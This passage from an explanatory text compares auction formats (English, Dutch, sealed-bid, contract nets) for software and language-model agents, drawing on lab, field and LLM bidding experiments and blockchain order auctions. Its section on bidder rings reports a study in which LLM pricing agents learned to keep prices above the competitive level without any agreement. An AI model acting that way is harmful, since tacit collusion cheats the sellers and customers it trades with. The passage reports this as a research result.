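Subcontracting also becomes riskier when the agents are language models, because every run costs money and they can keep delegating. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system in which two agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000. The paper proposes contracts that limit how much each contractor may spend and how long it may take. Under these contracts, the budgets that a contractor gives its subcontractors may not add up to more than its own.

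In their test on 70 programming problems, agents with such contracts used 90% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) than agents without them. They solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The token budget alone did not produce the whole saving, because the agents with contracts also received budget reminders and could make only three attempts instead of six. In 50 three-agent research projects, the subcontract budgets never exceeded the total. One agent still used 56,000 tokens against its own limit of 40,000, because the system can count a model call's tokens only after the call ends. A manager should therefore keep part of its budget in reserve.

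Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, propose bidding rules for Agent2Agent (A2A), a Google protocol that lets agents find each other and delegate tasks. A2A standardises the messages but not how a manager should choose among bids. Under the proposed rules, each bidder sends its bid only to the auctioneer, with a cryptographic fingerprint that stops the bidder from changing its price later. A checking program blocks any message that breaks the rules. The auctioneer can read the bids, though, so a dishonest one could still leak them to a favoured rival.

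Albayaydh and Zhao tested sealed bidding with two small Llama models, both now old. In each of 30 auctions per model, three agents valued an item at 40, 65 and 90, and the winner paid the second-highest bid, which makes truthful bidding the best strategy. The agent with the value of 90 won every time with both models. It always bid 90 with Llama 4 Scout, but with Llama 3.1 8B it did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. These inaccurate bids made little difference, because if the runner-up bids its value of 65, any bid in that range wins at the same price. But if a rival bid 85, a bid of 75 would lose an item the agent should have won.

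In another of their experiments, three agents had to divide five tasks among themselves without a manager. All three had to agree on the same division within six rounds, and they succeeded in only one of 24 trials. Albayaydh and Zhao attribute this partly to the rigid message format and the weakness of the model. A contract net does not need such agreement, because the manager alone decides who gets each task.

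## Ascending-price auctions: the English auction and its reverse form

In an English auction, the price rises as long as more than one bidder will pay it, and the last bidder left wins. The bidders compete openly, whereas in a contract net they do not see one another's bids, so the manager needs a second call to make them undercut each other.

### How the price moves

Suppose the seller at 60 offers its one delivery to all four buyers. It opens the bidding at 60 and requires each new bid to be at least 1 higher than the last. The buyers at 65, 75 and 85 drop out as the price passes their values, and the buyer at 100 wins at 85 or 86, depending on which of the last two buyers bids 85. In talks with this buyer alone, the seller could expect about 80.

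In an open-outcry auction, bidders call out their own bids. In a clock auction, a program raises the price in fixed steps and each bidder decides only whether to stay or leave. Bidders can see when a rival leaves if the clock is open, but not if it is closed. Larger steps end the auction sooner but make the price less exact. With steps of 10, a buyer who values the item at 100 pays 80 if it made the bid of 80 itself, but 90 if that bid came from a rival who values the item at 85.

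The seller can also set a reserve price, below which it will not sell. A reserve of 90 would raise the price by about 5 here, while a reserve of 105 would lose the sale. In an auction experiment in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), LLM agents set lower reserve prices than people did but earned similar profits. Their items sold more often, and competition between bidders still raised the price.

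A clock auction ends when one bidder is left. Internet auctions usually last for days while bidders come and go, so they need a closing rule, and most bidders need software to follow the bidding. *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions* (Roth and Ockenfels, 2002) describes eBay's proxy bidding. A bidder enters a maximum, and the site raises the bidder's bid only as far as needed to stay ahead. If the buyers with values of 100 and 85 both enter them as their maximums, the price jumps to about 86.

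In the reverse form, the sellers compete and the price falls. The buyer at 100 starts the clock at 100, the sellers at 90, 80 and 70 leave as the price passes their costs, and the seller at 60 wins at about 70. The outside option principle gave the same price for talks with the sellers at 60 and 70, but it assumed that everyone knew everyone's costs, and here the buyer knows none of them. (In a Dutch auction the price also falls, but there the first bidder to accept ends the auction.)

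A buyer can use a reverse clock auction to buy many things at once. Milgrom and Segal analysed a class of these auctions in which the buyer lowers its offers round by round and buys from the sellers who remain when the offers stop falling. In their simulations of the United States auction that reallocated television frequencies and ended in 2017, one auction of this class ran quickly and achieved low prices and high efficiency.

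### Why a bidder should stay until the price reaches its value

Values are private if each buyer knows what the delivery is worth to it and would not change its mind on learning what the others think. A buyer's best strategy is then to stay until the price reaches its value and leave at that point, whatever the others do. For the buyer who values the delivery at 85, leaving while the price is below 85 earns nothing, and staying might earn something. Above 85, winning would cost it more than the delivery is worth. The auction is strategy-proof, so the buyer does not need the forecasts of rivals' behaviour that parallel bargaining depends on.

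The agent still has to know its limit, which can be lower than its value. If the buyer that values the delivery at 100 could get the same delivery elsewhere for 78, it should leave the auction at 78.

William Vickrey showed in 1961 that a sealed auction can produce the same result. Every bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If all four buyers bid their values, the buyer at 100 wins and pays 85. The table shows what the buyer at 85 would gain from three different bids.

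| Highest rival bid | Bid of 80 | Bid of 85 | Bid of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 82 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 88 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A truthful bid is never worse than the others, because the bid determines only whether the buyer wins, while the rivals determine the price.

### People play the clock better

English and sealed second-price auctions are equivalent in theory, but people bid differently in them. Levin, Kagel and Harstad (1987), in *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values*, found that prices in English auctions closely matched the theoretical prediction after a brief learning period, while prices in sealed second-price auctions stayed above it. Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Bidder Behaviour in First-, Second-, and Third-Price Auctions*, later found that 67% of bids in second-price auctions were above the bidder's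 value and 27% were equal to it.

Li (2017) proposed an explanation in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*. When the clock stands at 70, the buyer at 85 gets at most 0 by leaving and at least 0 by staying until 85, so it can see that staying is safe without thinking about its rivals. In the sealed auction, a bid of 90 might win at 61 and earn 24, while a bid of 85 might win nothing. To see that 85 is the better bid, the buyer has to compare the two bids for each possible rival bid, as the table does. Li calls a mechanism obviously strategy-proof if, at any point where a bidder might depart from the right strategy, the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of departing.

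Li tested this with 144 students in groups of four, who played ten rounds of one format. He measured how far the second-highest bid was from the second-highest value. The gap averaged $8.04 with sealed bids and $3.19 with a clock in the first five rounds, and $4.99 and $1.77 in the last five. A winner who played perfectly could expect to earn only about $4, so the errors in the sealed auction were large. Li found a similar difference in a less familiar variant of the two auctions, but he calls these results preliminary evidence for his theory.

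The clock also leaves the auctioneer less room to cheat, as Akbarpour and Li (2017) show in *Credible Auctions*.

### How language models bid

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, tested five language models, all now superseded, in seven auction formats with three bidders each. They compared the results with human behaviour reconstructed from the statistics in published experiments. The table shows the average distance between bids and values, as a percentage of the average value, in the three formats where bidding one's value is the best strategy and bidders' values tend to be high or low together.

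| Bidders | Sealed second-price auction | Open clock | Closed clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9.3% | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10.7% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.6% | 5.7% | Too few bids |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.0% | Too few bids | 1.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 1.4% | No bids | No bids |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.1% | Too few bids | Too few bids |

The clock reduced errors wherever there were enough bids to judge. With sealed bids, GPT-4o erred about as much as people did, and with a clock it erred much less. In the sealed auction, however, 80% of people's errors were overbids, while 92% of GPT-4o's were underbids. A simulation with such models may therefore show a designer which format is harder to play, but it would give a misleading estimate of the price.

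In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had models write a short plan before each bid. In the sealed auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the most common plan was to bid slightly below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if the winner pays its own bid. GPT-4o said it would bid below its value in 66% of its plans when the winner paid the highest bid, 68% when it paid the second-highest and 60% when it paid the third-highest, so its stated strategy was much the same under all three payment rules.

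In Zhu and colleagues' auctions, with values from $0 to $49, the clock reduced the average underbid for all four models. Gemma 3 27B improved most, from $5.30 below value to $0.30, while Gemini 2.0 Flash improved only from $1.60 to $1.20. Better instructions also helped in the sealed auction. A prompt that set out what happens if the bidder wins or loses cut the average error from $3.20 to $1.29, and one that explained that a bid decides only whether the bidder wins cut it to $1.95. Both gains narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for all twenty prompts tried. Asking models to think about their opponents increased the error from $3.16 to $3.93, and telling them to be averse to risk increased it to $4.71. Giving a bidding agent a cautious personality may therefore make it bid worse.

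Stronger models need the clock less. GPT-5-mini was already close to the best strategy with sealed bids. In the clock auctions, its output explicitly described that strategy, but it never completed the step-by-step procedure, so Shah and colleagues recorded no bids. Asking any language model to decide at every step is also wasteful. A clock that rises from 60 to 85 in steps of 0.5 requires about 50 decisions, which would take 25 to 250 seconds at Prakash's estimate of 0.5 to 5 seconds per response. It is better for the model to work out its limit once and give it to a simple proxy program.

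The model's task is harder if the winner pays its own bid, because the model must weigh a higher chance of winning against a smaller profit. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) gave six small reasoning models a list of possible bids and the chance of winning with each. When the models were limited to 768 reasoning tokens, their wrong answers leaned towards the highest bid on the list and cost 7% to 17% of the profit an exact calculator would have earned. Five of the models nearly matched the calculator when the limit was 4,096 tokens.

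### When nobody is sure of the value

Staying in until the price reaches one's own value works only if the bidder knows that value. Suppose that the four delivery firms compete for a new route that would cost any of them the same amount. They estimate the cost at 60, 66, 74 and 80, and the true cost is the average, 70. If each firm stays until the price falls to its own estimate, the firm with the lowest estimate wins at 66 and loses 4. This is the winner's curse, which arises because the bidder with the most optimistic estimate tends to win when the value or cost is common to all bidders.

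An open clock lets the firms correct their estimates as rivals leave. Suppose each firm calculates the average as if every remaining rival had the same estimate as its own. The firm with the highest estimate leaves at 80. The next firm averages one estimate of 80 and three of 74, and leaves at 75.5. The third firm has seen both leave and can work out their estimates, so it averages 80, 74, 66 and 66 and leaves at 71.5. The winner is paid 71.5 and earns 1.5.

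Firms that submit sealed bids cannot make these corrections, so a careful firm has to add a safety margin to its bid. Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber proved in 1982 that if the bidders' estimates tend to be high or low together, an English auction earns the seller on average at least as much as a sealed second-price auction, which earns at least as much as a sealed auction in which the winner pays its own bid. A bidder profits from what it alone knows, and this advantage shrinks when the price also reflects what its rivals know. In the reverse form, the buyer pays less on average.

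These results assume that bidders allow for the winner's curse, and inexperienced ones often do not. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) analyses an experiment in which two bidders each saw a number between 1 and 4, and the prize was worth the sum of both numbers. A naive bidder bids its own number plus 2.5, the average of the number it can't see. If both do this, the winner pays the loser's number plus 2.5, so it loses money whenever its own number is below 2.5. The winner earns 0.5 on average, half of what it would earn in equilibrium, where both bid twice their own number.

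Language models also make large errors in common-value auctions. In second-price auctions, GPT-5-mini's error was 0.2% with independent private values and 14.8% with a common value. The other four models had common-value errors of 27% to 41%, compared with 18% for people. Shah and colleagues ran their common-value auctions only with sealed bids, so they did not test whether models would learn from seeing rivals drop out.

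### Last-minute bids

If an auction closes at a fixed time, entering one's maximum early is no longer always best. Suppose the buyer at 85 has bid 66 and raises its bid only when someone outbids it. If the buyer at 100 enters its maximum early, the two push the price up to about 85. If the buyer at 100 waits until the last few seconds, its rival has no time to respond, and the buyer at 100 wins at 67. Bidding this late, known as sniping, also lets experts hide what they know. One antiques bidder told Roth and Ockenfels that an early bid from a known expert authenticates the item for everyone else.

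Roth and Ockenfels compared 240 auctions on eBay, which closed at a fixed time, with 240 on Amazon, which extended an auction until ten minutes had passed without a bid. On eBay, 89 auctions received a bid in the last minute, while only one did on Amazon. More experienced bidders bid later on eBay but earlier on Amazon, which suggests that they were responding to the rules and not just procrastinating. Late bidding, or sniping, is risky, though, since about 4.5% of the late bids that one sniping service placed in September 2000 failed to get through.

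The usual remedy is Amazon's extension rule. Different people may have chosen the two sites, so Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005) ran a controlled experiment, *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*, and found that the closing rule alone could produce the difference. Shah and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-4o. The winner made its decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 63% of auctions with a fixed close and 7% of those with an extension.

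An extension should raise the seller's income when values are private, because fewer bids are lost. Roth and Ockenfels do not recommend it for every good, since experts who can recognise a valuable antique may prefer a fixed close, which lets them keep that knowledge to themselves.

### Fake bidders and bidder rings

The seller can also cheat by using a fake bidder, or shill, to raise the price. If the seller at 60 knew that the best buyer would pay 100, a shill could push the price from 85 to 99. eBay bans shill bids, but *Shill-Proof Auctions* (Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden, 2024) cites an estimate that nearly 10% of bidders on eBay Motors are shills.

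A suitable reserve price can remove the seller's temptation to place shill bids if the seller does not know the individual buyers' values. Suppose the item is worth 60 to the seller, who knows only that each buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 100, and one real buyer is left at a price of 70. Selling now earns 10. A shill bid that forces the price to 71 would earn 11 but has a 1 in 30 chance of losing the buyer, so its expected profit is about 10.6. At a price of 80, using a shill bid to raise the price by 1 reduces the expected profit from 20 to 19.95. A seller that sets a reserve of 80 therefore has no reason to use shills afterwards.

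Buyers can see the reserve before they decide whether to take part, though it does not make the delivery cheaper. One time in 16, however, all four buyers would value the delivery at less than 80 and the seller would not sell. The argument fails if buyers' values are strongly related, as they may be for works of art, because the seller then learns more from the bidding about what the last buyer would pay.

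Buyers can cheat too, by forming a ring. If the buyers at 100 and 85 agree that the second will stay out, the price falls from 85 to 75, and they can share the saving of 10. The economist Marc Robinson pointed out in 1985 that such agreements are stable in English auctions, because if the buyer at 85 breaks its promise, the buyer at 100 keeps bidding and still wins. In a sealed auction where the winner pays its own bid, the buyer at 100 would bid only about 76 under the same agreement, and its partner could win by secretly bidding 77.

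A seller who suspects a ring can therefore switch to sealed bids or set a reserve price. With a reserve of 80, this ring would save only 5. The seller can also look for payments between bidders, because the buyer at 85 gains nothing by staying out unless its partner pays it. Milgrom and Segal prove a similar property for their reverse clock auctions. Without such payments, no group of sellers can change its bids so that all its members gain.

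Software agents may keep their bids low without any agreement. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) found that LLM agents in a simulated market learned to set prices above the competitive level, and that small changes in the prompt affected how far above. In its repeated auctions, it gave agents one of two similar prompts, which mentioned either that lower bids lead to lower payments or that higher bids are more likely to win. A seller cannot detect this restraint by looking for payments between bidders, but a reserve price limits the seller's loss.

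### Contracts with more than a price

A price-only auction can choose the wrong seller when other terms matter. Suppose the buyer will pay up to 100, one seller will accept as little as 60, and another will accept as little as 70. Guaranteed punctuality is worth an extra 15 to the buyer, and providing it would cost the first seller 20 but the second only 2. If the sellers bid on price alone, the first wins at 70 without the guarantee, and the buyer gains 30.

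The usual remedy is a scoring rule, announced in advance by the buyer, that turns each package of terms into a single number. The score could be the package's value minus its price, and the sellers then raise their scores until only one is left. The seller at 60 can score at most 40 without the guarantee. The seller at 70 can score higher with it, so it wins with a score of about 40, at a price above 70. The buyer gains 10 more than in the price-only auction.

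If the buyer keeps its scoring rule secret, sellers have to guess what it wants. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested eleven language models as sellers in repeated sealed auctions of this kind. Each model competed with three rule-based sellers for 24 customers, choosing three product features and a price for each customer in every round. The model saw each winning offer but not how the customer had scored it. Even the most profitable model, Claude Opus 4.6, earned less than a third of what a seller with full knowledge could have earned.

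Gemini 3.1 Pro won more of its auctions than Opus (78% versus 68%) but earned less per win ($1.83 versus $2.39). Partway through, half of the customers changed their preferences without notice, and some of the models that had learned fastest before the change were among the slowest to adapt. Publishing a scoring rule would spare sellers much of the guesswork about buyers' preferences, but it would also show them how much the buyer is willing to pay for each feature.

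## Descending-price auctions: the Dutch auction

A Dutch auction starts at a price higher than any bidder is likely to pay and lowers it until one bidder accepts. That bidder wins and pays that price. Suppose the seller at 60 offers its delivery to the four buyers, starting at 120 and lowering the price by 1 every second. If the buyer at 100 accepts at 75, the sale ends without any message from the other three buyers.

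### One message ends the sale

In an English auction, the buyers at 65, 75 and 85 reveal their values when they drop out, whereas in a Dutch auction the seller learns only that none of them stopped the clock above 75. Moallemi and Robinson (2024), in *Loss-Versus-Fair*, count this as an advantage in markets that charge a fee for every message, because losing bidders usually pay nothing and reveal nothing about their plans. Shill bids don't help the seller either, because the first bid ends the auction and a shill bid would leave the delivery unsold.

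The name comes from the flower auction in Aalsmeer, the Netherlands. *Time is money* (Katok and Kwasnica, 2008) reports that the auction traded flowers and plants worth over 2 billion guilders a year and had to sell thousands of perishable lots. Each lot contains many identical units. The buyer who stops the clock says how many units it wants, and the auctioneer restarts the clock at a higher price for the rest. A buyer who lets the first round pass may get a lower price in the next, or find nothing left.

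In other versions for several units, all winners pay the same price, as in the design tested in *Information Effects in Uniform Price Multi-Unit Dutch Auctions*. If a seller offered two deliveries and the buyers who valued them at 100 and 85 claimed them at 78 and 70, both would pay 70. Some fish markets, including Honolulu's and Sydney's, combine the falling clock with an English auction. Hafalir, Kesten and colleagues (2025), in *When Speed is of Essence*, show that when time is costly, an auctioneer with few bidders does better with this hybrid than with a pure Dutch auction.

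### Where to stop the clock

A bidder in a Dutch auction chooses only the price at which it will stop the clock, so it makes the same decision as a bidder in a first-price sealed-bid auction, where the winner pays its own bid. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) describes a sealed bid as a planned time to accept in a Dutch auction.

Bidding one's full value guarantees a profit of zero, so a bidder has to stop below it. To find out how far below, suppose that n buyers have private values, each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and that the seller will take any price. Suppose also that every rival stops at some fraction k of its value. A buyer with value v who plans to stop at b beats any rival whose value is below b/k, which has probability b/(100k). Its expected profit is therefore

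(v − b) × [b/(100k)]^(n−1)

A lower b increases the profit from winning but makes winning less likely. The two effects balance when (n − 1)(v − b) = b, which gives

b = (n − 1)/n × v

The fraction k has dropped out, so when every buyer follows this rule, none can gain by departing from it. With four bidders, the buyer at 100 stops at 75. Stopping at 80 would earn it 20 instead of 25. Waiting until 70 would earn 30 with a probability of 81%, or 24.4 on average. Economists use the term bid shading for bidding below one's value. If the seller refuses to go below its cost of 60, the buyer at 100 has to stop earlier, at about 78, because buyers with values just above 60 can no longer shade much.

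A buyer can run the same auction in reverse by starting with a low offer and raising it until a seller accepts. If the costs of four sellers are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, each should accept when the offer reaches its cost plus a quarter of the difference between that cost and 100. The seller whose cost is 60 accepts 70, the same price as in the reverse English auction.

Watching the clock gives bidders in a Dutch auction no advantage over sealed bidders. Suppose the buyer at 85 plans to accept at 63.75, and nobody has accepted when the price reaches 70. Its chance of winning at 63.75 has risen from 61% to 76%, and its chance of winning at 70 has risen from 81% to 100%. Because nobody accepted earlier, the chance of winning at every remaining price has grown by the same factor, so the plan that was best before the auction is still the best.

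### Revenue equivalence

The highest of four values drawn between 0 and 100 is 80 on average, and the buyer who holds it stops the auction at three quarters of that value, so the seller earns 60 on average. In an English auction, the seller earns the second-highest value, which also averages 60. The two prices can differ widely in a single sale. In the delivery market, the English auction brings 85 and the Dutch auction brings 75. If the other three buyers had valued the delivery at 55, 40 and 20, the English price would have been 55 and the Dutch price still 75.

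The averages agree because each buyer stops the clock at the price it would expect to pay if it won an English auction. For the buyer who values the item at 100, that price is 75, the average of the highest of three rival values.

William Vickrey compared the formats in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), and later economists extended his result into the revenue equivalence theorem. The theorem assumes that bidders are risk-neutral, caring only about their average profit, that each knows its own value for the item, and that these values are drawn independently from the same distribution. Under these assumptions, any two auction formats earn the seller the same revenue on average if both always give the item to the bidder with the highest value and leave a bidder with the lowest possible value no profit.

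The proof starts from a bidder's profit. Let P(x) be the chance that a bidder with value x wins. A bidder whose value is 1 higher could copy the bidding of one whose value is 1 lower, and would earn 1 more each time it won. Its expected profit must therefore rise with its value at the rate P, which gives

U(v) = ∫₀ᵛ P(x) dx

With P(x) = (x/100)³, a buyer who values the item at 100 has an expected profit of 25. Any auction format that picks the same winner has the same P, so the buyers' expected profits are the same. The total to be shared is also the same, so the seller's expected revenue is too.

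### When the equivalence fails

Risk-averse buyers will give up some profit to make winning more likely. If a buyer values a profit of x at √x, the best stopping price among four such buyers rises from 3/4 to 6/7 of the buyer's value. A buyer whose value is 100 stops at 85.7, and the seller's average revenue rises from 60 to 68.6. An English auction still earns 60, because a buyer's best strategy is to stay in until the price reaches their value, whatever their attitude to risk. Risk aversion affects the Dutch auction and the first-price sealed-bid auction equally, so the two remain equivalent.

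The theorem also fails when bidders are unequal. Suppose there are two buyers, a strong one whose value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 and a weak one whose value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 50. In equilibrium, neither stops the auction at a price above 33.3. The weak buyer stops closer to its value because its rival is usually stronger. With a value of 50 it stops at 33.3, while a strong buyer with the same value waits until the price falls to 21.5. A weak buyer with a value of 45 would beat a strong one with a value of 60, so the delivery sometimes goes to the buyer who values it less. The seller still earns more on average, 23.0 compared with 20.8 in an English auction. Other kinds of inequality can reverse that ranking.

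Milgrom and Weber (1982) proved in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* that when bidders' values tend to be high or low together, the Dutch auction ties with the first-price sealed-bid auction for the lowest average price among the four standard formats. They also showed that a seller can raise the average price by committing to publish expert appraisals.

### Opposite results in the laboratory and the field

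Cox, Roberson and Smith (1982), in *Theory and Behavior of Single Object Auctions*, tested whether people treat the Dutch auction and the first-price sealed-bid auction alike. In one of their set-ups, described in EconPort's *Dutch Auction and First-Price Sealed-Bid Auction*, buyers received random values of up to $16.90, and the Dutch clock started at $17.70 and fell by $0.40 every two seconds. Prices were significantly higher with sealed bids, by 3% to 5%.

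In 1999 David Lucking-Reiley found the reverse in an online field experiment. He bought $1,600 worth of collectible Magic cards and sold matched copies in both formats, varying which format came first. The Dutch auctions brought significantly higher prices.

To explain their result, Cox and his colleagues suggested that bidders might enjoy the suspense of waiting or might miscalculate their chances of winning as the price fell. In a later experiment, they tripled the payoffs, which should have shrunk the price gap if bidders were giving up money for suspense. Prices did not change significantly, which EconPort takes as support for miscalculation. Neither explanation accounts for Lucking-Reiley's result.

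His clock, however, had fallen by only about 5% a day, so Katok and Kwasnica varied the clock speed and kept everything else the same. Three bidders, whose values for the item ranged from 1 to 100 tokens, competed in each auction. The Dutch price started at 100 and fell by 5 every 1, 10 or 30 seconds. Six groups of six people took part in each condition.

| Format | Average price | Auctions won by the bidder with the highest value | Average length |
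|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, 1 second per step | 58.9 | 85% | 53 seconds |
| Dutch, 10 seconds per step | 62.9 | 88% | 94 seconds |
| Dutch, 30 seconds per step | 66.6 | 90% | 264 seconds |
| First-price sealed bid | 64.9 | 89% | 19 seconds |

With three risk-neutral bidders the average price should have been 50, so people overbid in every condition. The fast clock reproduced the laboratory ranking, and the slowest clock reproduced the field ranking. Slow reactions do not explain the low prices on the fast clock, because bidders had plenty of time at 10 seconds per step and still paid less than sealed bidders. Miscalculation is also a poor explanation, since it should have had a similar effect at every speed.

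Katok and Kwasnica instead suggest that each step of the clock gives bidders a little enjoyment, a, and each second costs them a little patience, c. With N bidders and d seconds per step, the stopping price becomes

b = (N − 1)/(N + a − cd) × v

Their estimates were 0.27 tokens of enjoyment per step and 0.0143 tokens of cost per second. With these values, the two formats should earn the same when each clock step lasts about 19 seconds. The formula also suggests why Aalsmeer can use a fast clock. At one second per step, the Dutch auction loses about 8% of its revenue with three bidders but only about 1% with 20.

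The evidence that a slow clock earns more than sealed bids is weaker than the evidence that a fast clock earns less. The slowest clock earned only 2% more, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and took 14 times as long. It was also nearly 3,000 times as fast as Lucking-Reiley's clock. Katok and Kwasnica call clock speed only a plausible explanation for the conflicting results.

Carare and Rothkopf (2005), in *Slow Dutch Auctions*, offer an explanation better suited to auctions that last for days. A bidder who waits has to come back, which takes time and attention. Suppose the price is 80 today and will be 75 tomorrow. The buyer who values the item at 100 should wait if the chance that nobody else buys overnight is above 80%. If returning costs the buyer the equivalent of 2, the chance has to be above 88%, so the buyer is more likely to buy today. In their models, the seller's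 revenue rises with the cost of returning, within a certain range. But slowing the clock too much might drive away bidders with low values, who, unlike Katok and Kwasnica's subjects, do not have to take part.

### Speed, ties and guesswork in software

A program gets no enjoyment from suspense and uses almost no resources to watch a clock, so a slow clock should not raise its bids unless its owner needs the item soon. Network delay matters more. If the price falls by 10 a second and a buyer's message takes 0.3 seconds to arrive, an acceptance sent at 75 will reach the seller when the price is 72. A rival's acceptance sent at 73 will arrive first if its delay is under 0.1 seconds.

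One remedy is to hold each price for longer than the slowest message takes, as *Novel Blockchain-based Protocols for Electronic Voting and Auctions* (2025) recommends for auctions on blockchains. Holding prices longer slows the auction, however, and larger price drops make ties more likely. If the price drops from 80 to 70, buyers who would have accepted at 75 and 72 may both accept at 70. The seller can choose between them by arrival time, which rewards fast connections, or at random, which may pick the buyer who values the item less. The seller could also ask the tied buyers for a further sealed bid.

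A buying agent's harder task is to estimate how many rivals it has. If the buyer at 100 thinks it has only one rival, it will plan to stop at 50 and lose to the buyer at 85, who stops at 63.75. If it thinks it has nine rivals, it will stop at 90 and pay 15 too much. *Open vs. Sealed* (2026) notes that a Dutch auction gives bidders no information during the sale to correct such errors, and that a bidder who thinks slowly can lose on a fast clock to a rival who values the item less. An LLM agent could lose this way unless it decides its price beforehand and leaves the clock to a proxy program, as in an English auction. Agents that learn their bids by trial and error can instead settle on low prices.

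The advice to decide beforehand does not hold if finding out the item's value is expensive. Suppose a delivery is worth either 100 or 40 to a buyer, with equal probability, and finding out which costs 10. At a price p between 40 and 100, the expected gain from checking is (100 − p)/2 − 10, which is positive only below 80. The buyer can wait until the price falls below 80 and save the 10 if a rival accepts earlier. In a sealed auction, it would have to pay for the check before bidding, without knowing whether it had any chance of winning. *Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search* (2016) proves that a Dutch auction with such costs works like one without them in which each buyer's value is capped, here at 80.

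### Filling orders on blockchains

The most active automated Dutch auctions now sell digital tokens on blockchains, which are shared ledgers of transactions. A program on the ledger lowers the price over time, and the first buyer to pay the current price wins. Lending services use these auctions to sell collateral that is no longer worth enough to secure a borrower's loan, and exchanges use them to fill customers' orders.

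These buyers can all see the market price of a token elsewhere, so they hardly need to guess its value. The seller's main risk is that the clock keeps falling between blocks, when nobody can buy. Moallemi and Robinson calculated the average loss compared with the market price as

loss = 1 / {1 + (δ/σ²) × [√(1 + 2σ²/(δ²Δt)) − 1]}

where δ is the rate at which the price falls relative to the market, σ the volatility of the market price, and Δt the average time between blocks. The table applies their formulas to a token whose price moves by about 5% a day, with 12 seconds between blocks and an auction that starts 0.1% above the market.

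| Fall in price per second | Average loss | Average time to sale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.05% | 148 seconds |
| 0.01% | 0.13% | 23 seconds |
| 0.1% | 1.19% | 13 seconds |

A seller gains little by slowing the clock beyond a certain point, because with 12-second blocks they lose at least 0.04% at any speed. Shorter blocks help more, and reducing the time between them to two seconds cuts the loss at the middle speed from 0.13% to 0.03%.

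If several buyers want the token in the same block, they offer fees for an earlier place in it, and those fees go to whoever assembles the block, not to the seller. Faster ordering reduces this competition. *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition* (2026) studied Base, a blockchain that orders transactions in 200-millisecond windows, and estimated an average of 0.14 rival trading programs per window. Most windows therefore have no contest. As windows shrink towards zero, the first buyer to arrive wins.

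UniswapX, a trading service run by the exchange Uniswap, uses the Dutch auction as a fallback. According to Uniswap's *Auction Types*, a customer who wants to swap tokens signs an order that states the least they will accept. Uniswap asks a group of approved trading firms for final quotes, and the firm with the highest quote gets the exclusive right to fill the order for about 24 seconds on the Ethereum blockchain and 2 to 4 seconds on others. If that firm does not fill the order, the amount that a firm must pay the customer falls for about a minute, from roughly the failed quote to the customer's minimum, and any firm may accept. If none does, the order expires.

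The request for quotes works much like a first-price sealed-bid auction, so the customer's order goes first through a sealed auction and then through a Dutch auction, which is strategically equivalent. Orders on the Arbitrum blockchain went straight to an open Dutch auction until June 2026, when Uniswap (2026) introduced the request for quotes there too. Sealed quotes can settle an order without waiting for the price to fall. Uniswap (2025) says that most swaps finish within a single block.

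Measured price gains for customers are modest. *Quantifying Price Improvement in Order Flow Auctions* (2024) found average improvements of 0.04% to 0.05% on Uniswap and its competitor 1inch. *Execution Welfare Across Solver-based DEXes* (Yuminaga, Chen and Sui, 2025) compared trades from August 2023 to February 2024 with simulated trades in Uniswap's ordinary pools, where a formula sets the price. For swaps between ether and a dollar-backed token, large UniswapX orders did up to 0.1% better than the newer type of pool, and orders below 5 ether did about the same or slightly worse. CoWSwap, a rival that settles orders in batches, beat the same pools by more than 0.2% on its largest orders. The simulations probably overstate the auctions' advantage because they sent each trade to one pool, while a good routing program can split an order among several.

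Yuminaga and colleagues found that two firms handled over 90% of UniswapX's volume. Zhang (2026), in *Incentives and Market Structure in Intent-Based Exchanges*, found that the sum of the firms' squared market shares, a measure of concentration, rose from 0.365 to 0.522 in late December 2025, mainly because of one firm. That is equivalent to a fall from 2.7 equal-sized firms to 1.9. These figures do not show how many firms bid in each auction, because losing firms may also be bidding. But if only two are bidding, each has reason to shade its bid much more than it would against three rivals. The ordinary pools limit the harm, because Uniswap sends an order to the auction only when the first quote from the trading firms beats the pools' price.

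## Choosing between an auction, a contract net and parallel bargaining

A buyer that wants one delivery can use any of these mechanisms, and in the delivery market they can all lead to the same price. A reverse English auction ends at about 70, the cost of the second-cheapest seller. Parallel bargaining also gives 70 under the outside option principle. If the seller whose cost is 60 believes its three rivals' costs are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, it will accept 70 in a reverse Dutch auction and bid 70 in a single-round contract net. The choice therefore depends on how far a market departs from these assumptions and on what the buyer needs besides a low price.

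| | Parallel bargaining | Contract net | Reverse English auction | Reverse Dutch auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the price | Bargaining in each thread, helped by rival offers | The winner's own bid | The cost at which the last rival leaves | The first offer that a seller accepts |
| Messages with four sellers | 32 | 13 | 3 exits, plus the clock's prices | 1 acceptance, plus the clock's prices |
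| When it ends | At any deal the buyer likes, or at its deadline | At the deadline for bids | When one seller is left | At the first acceptance |
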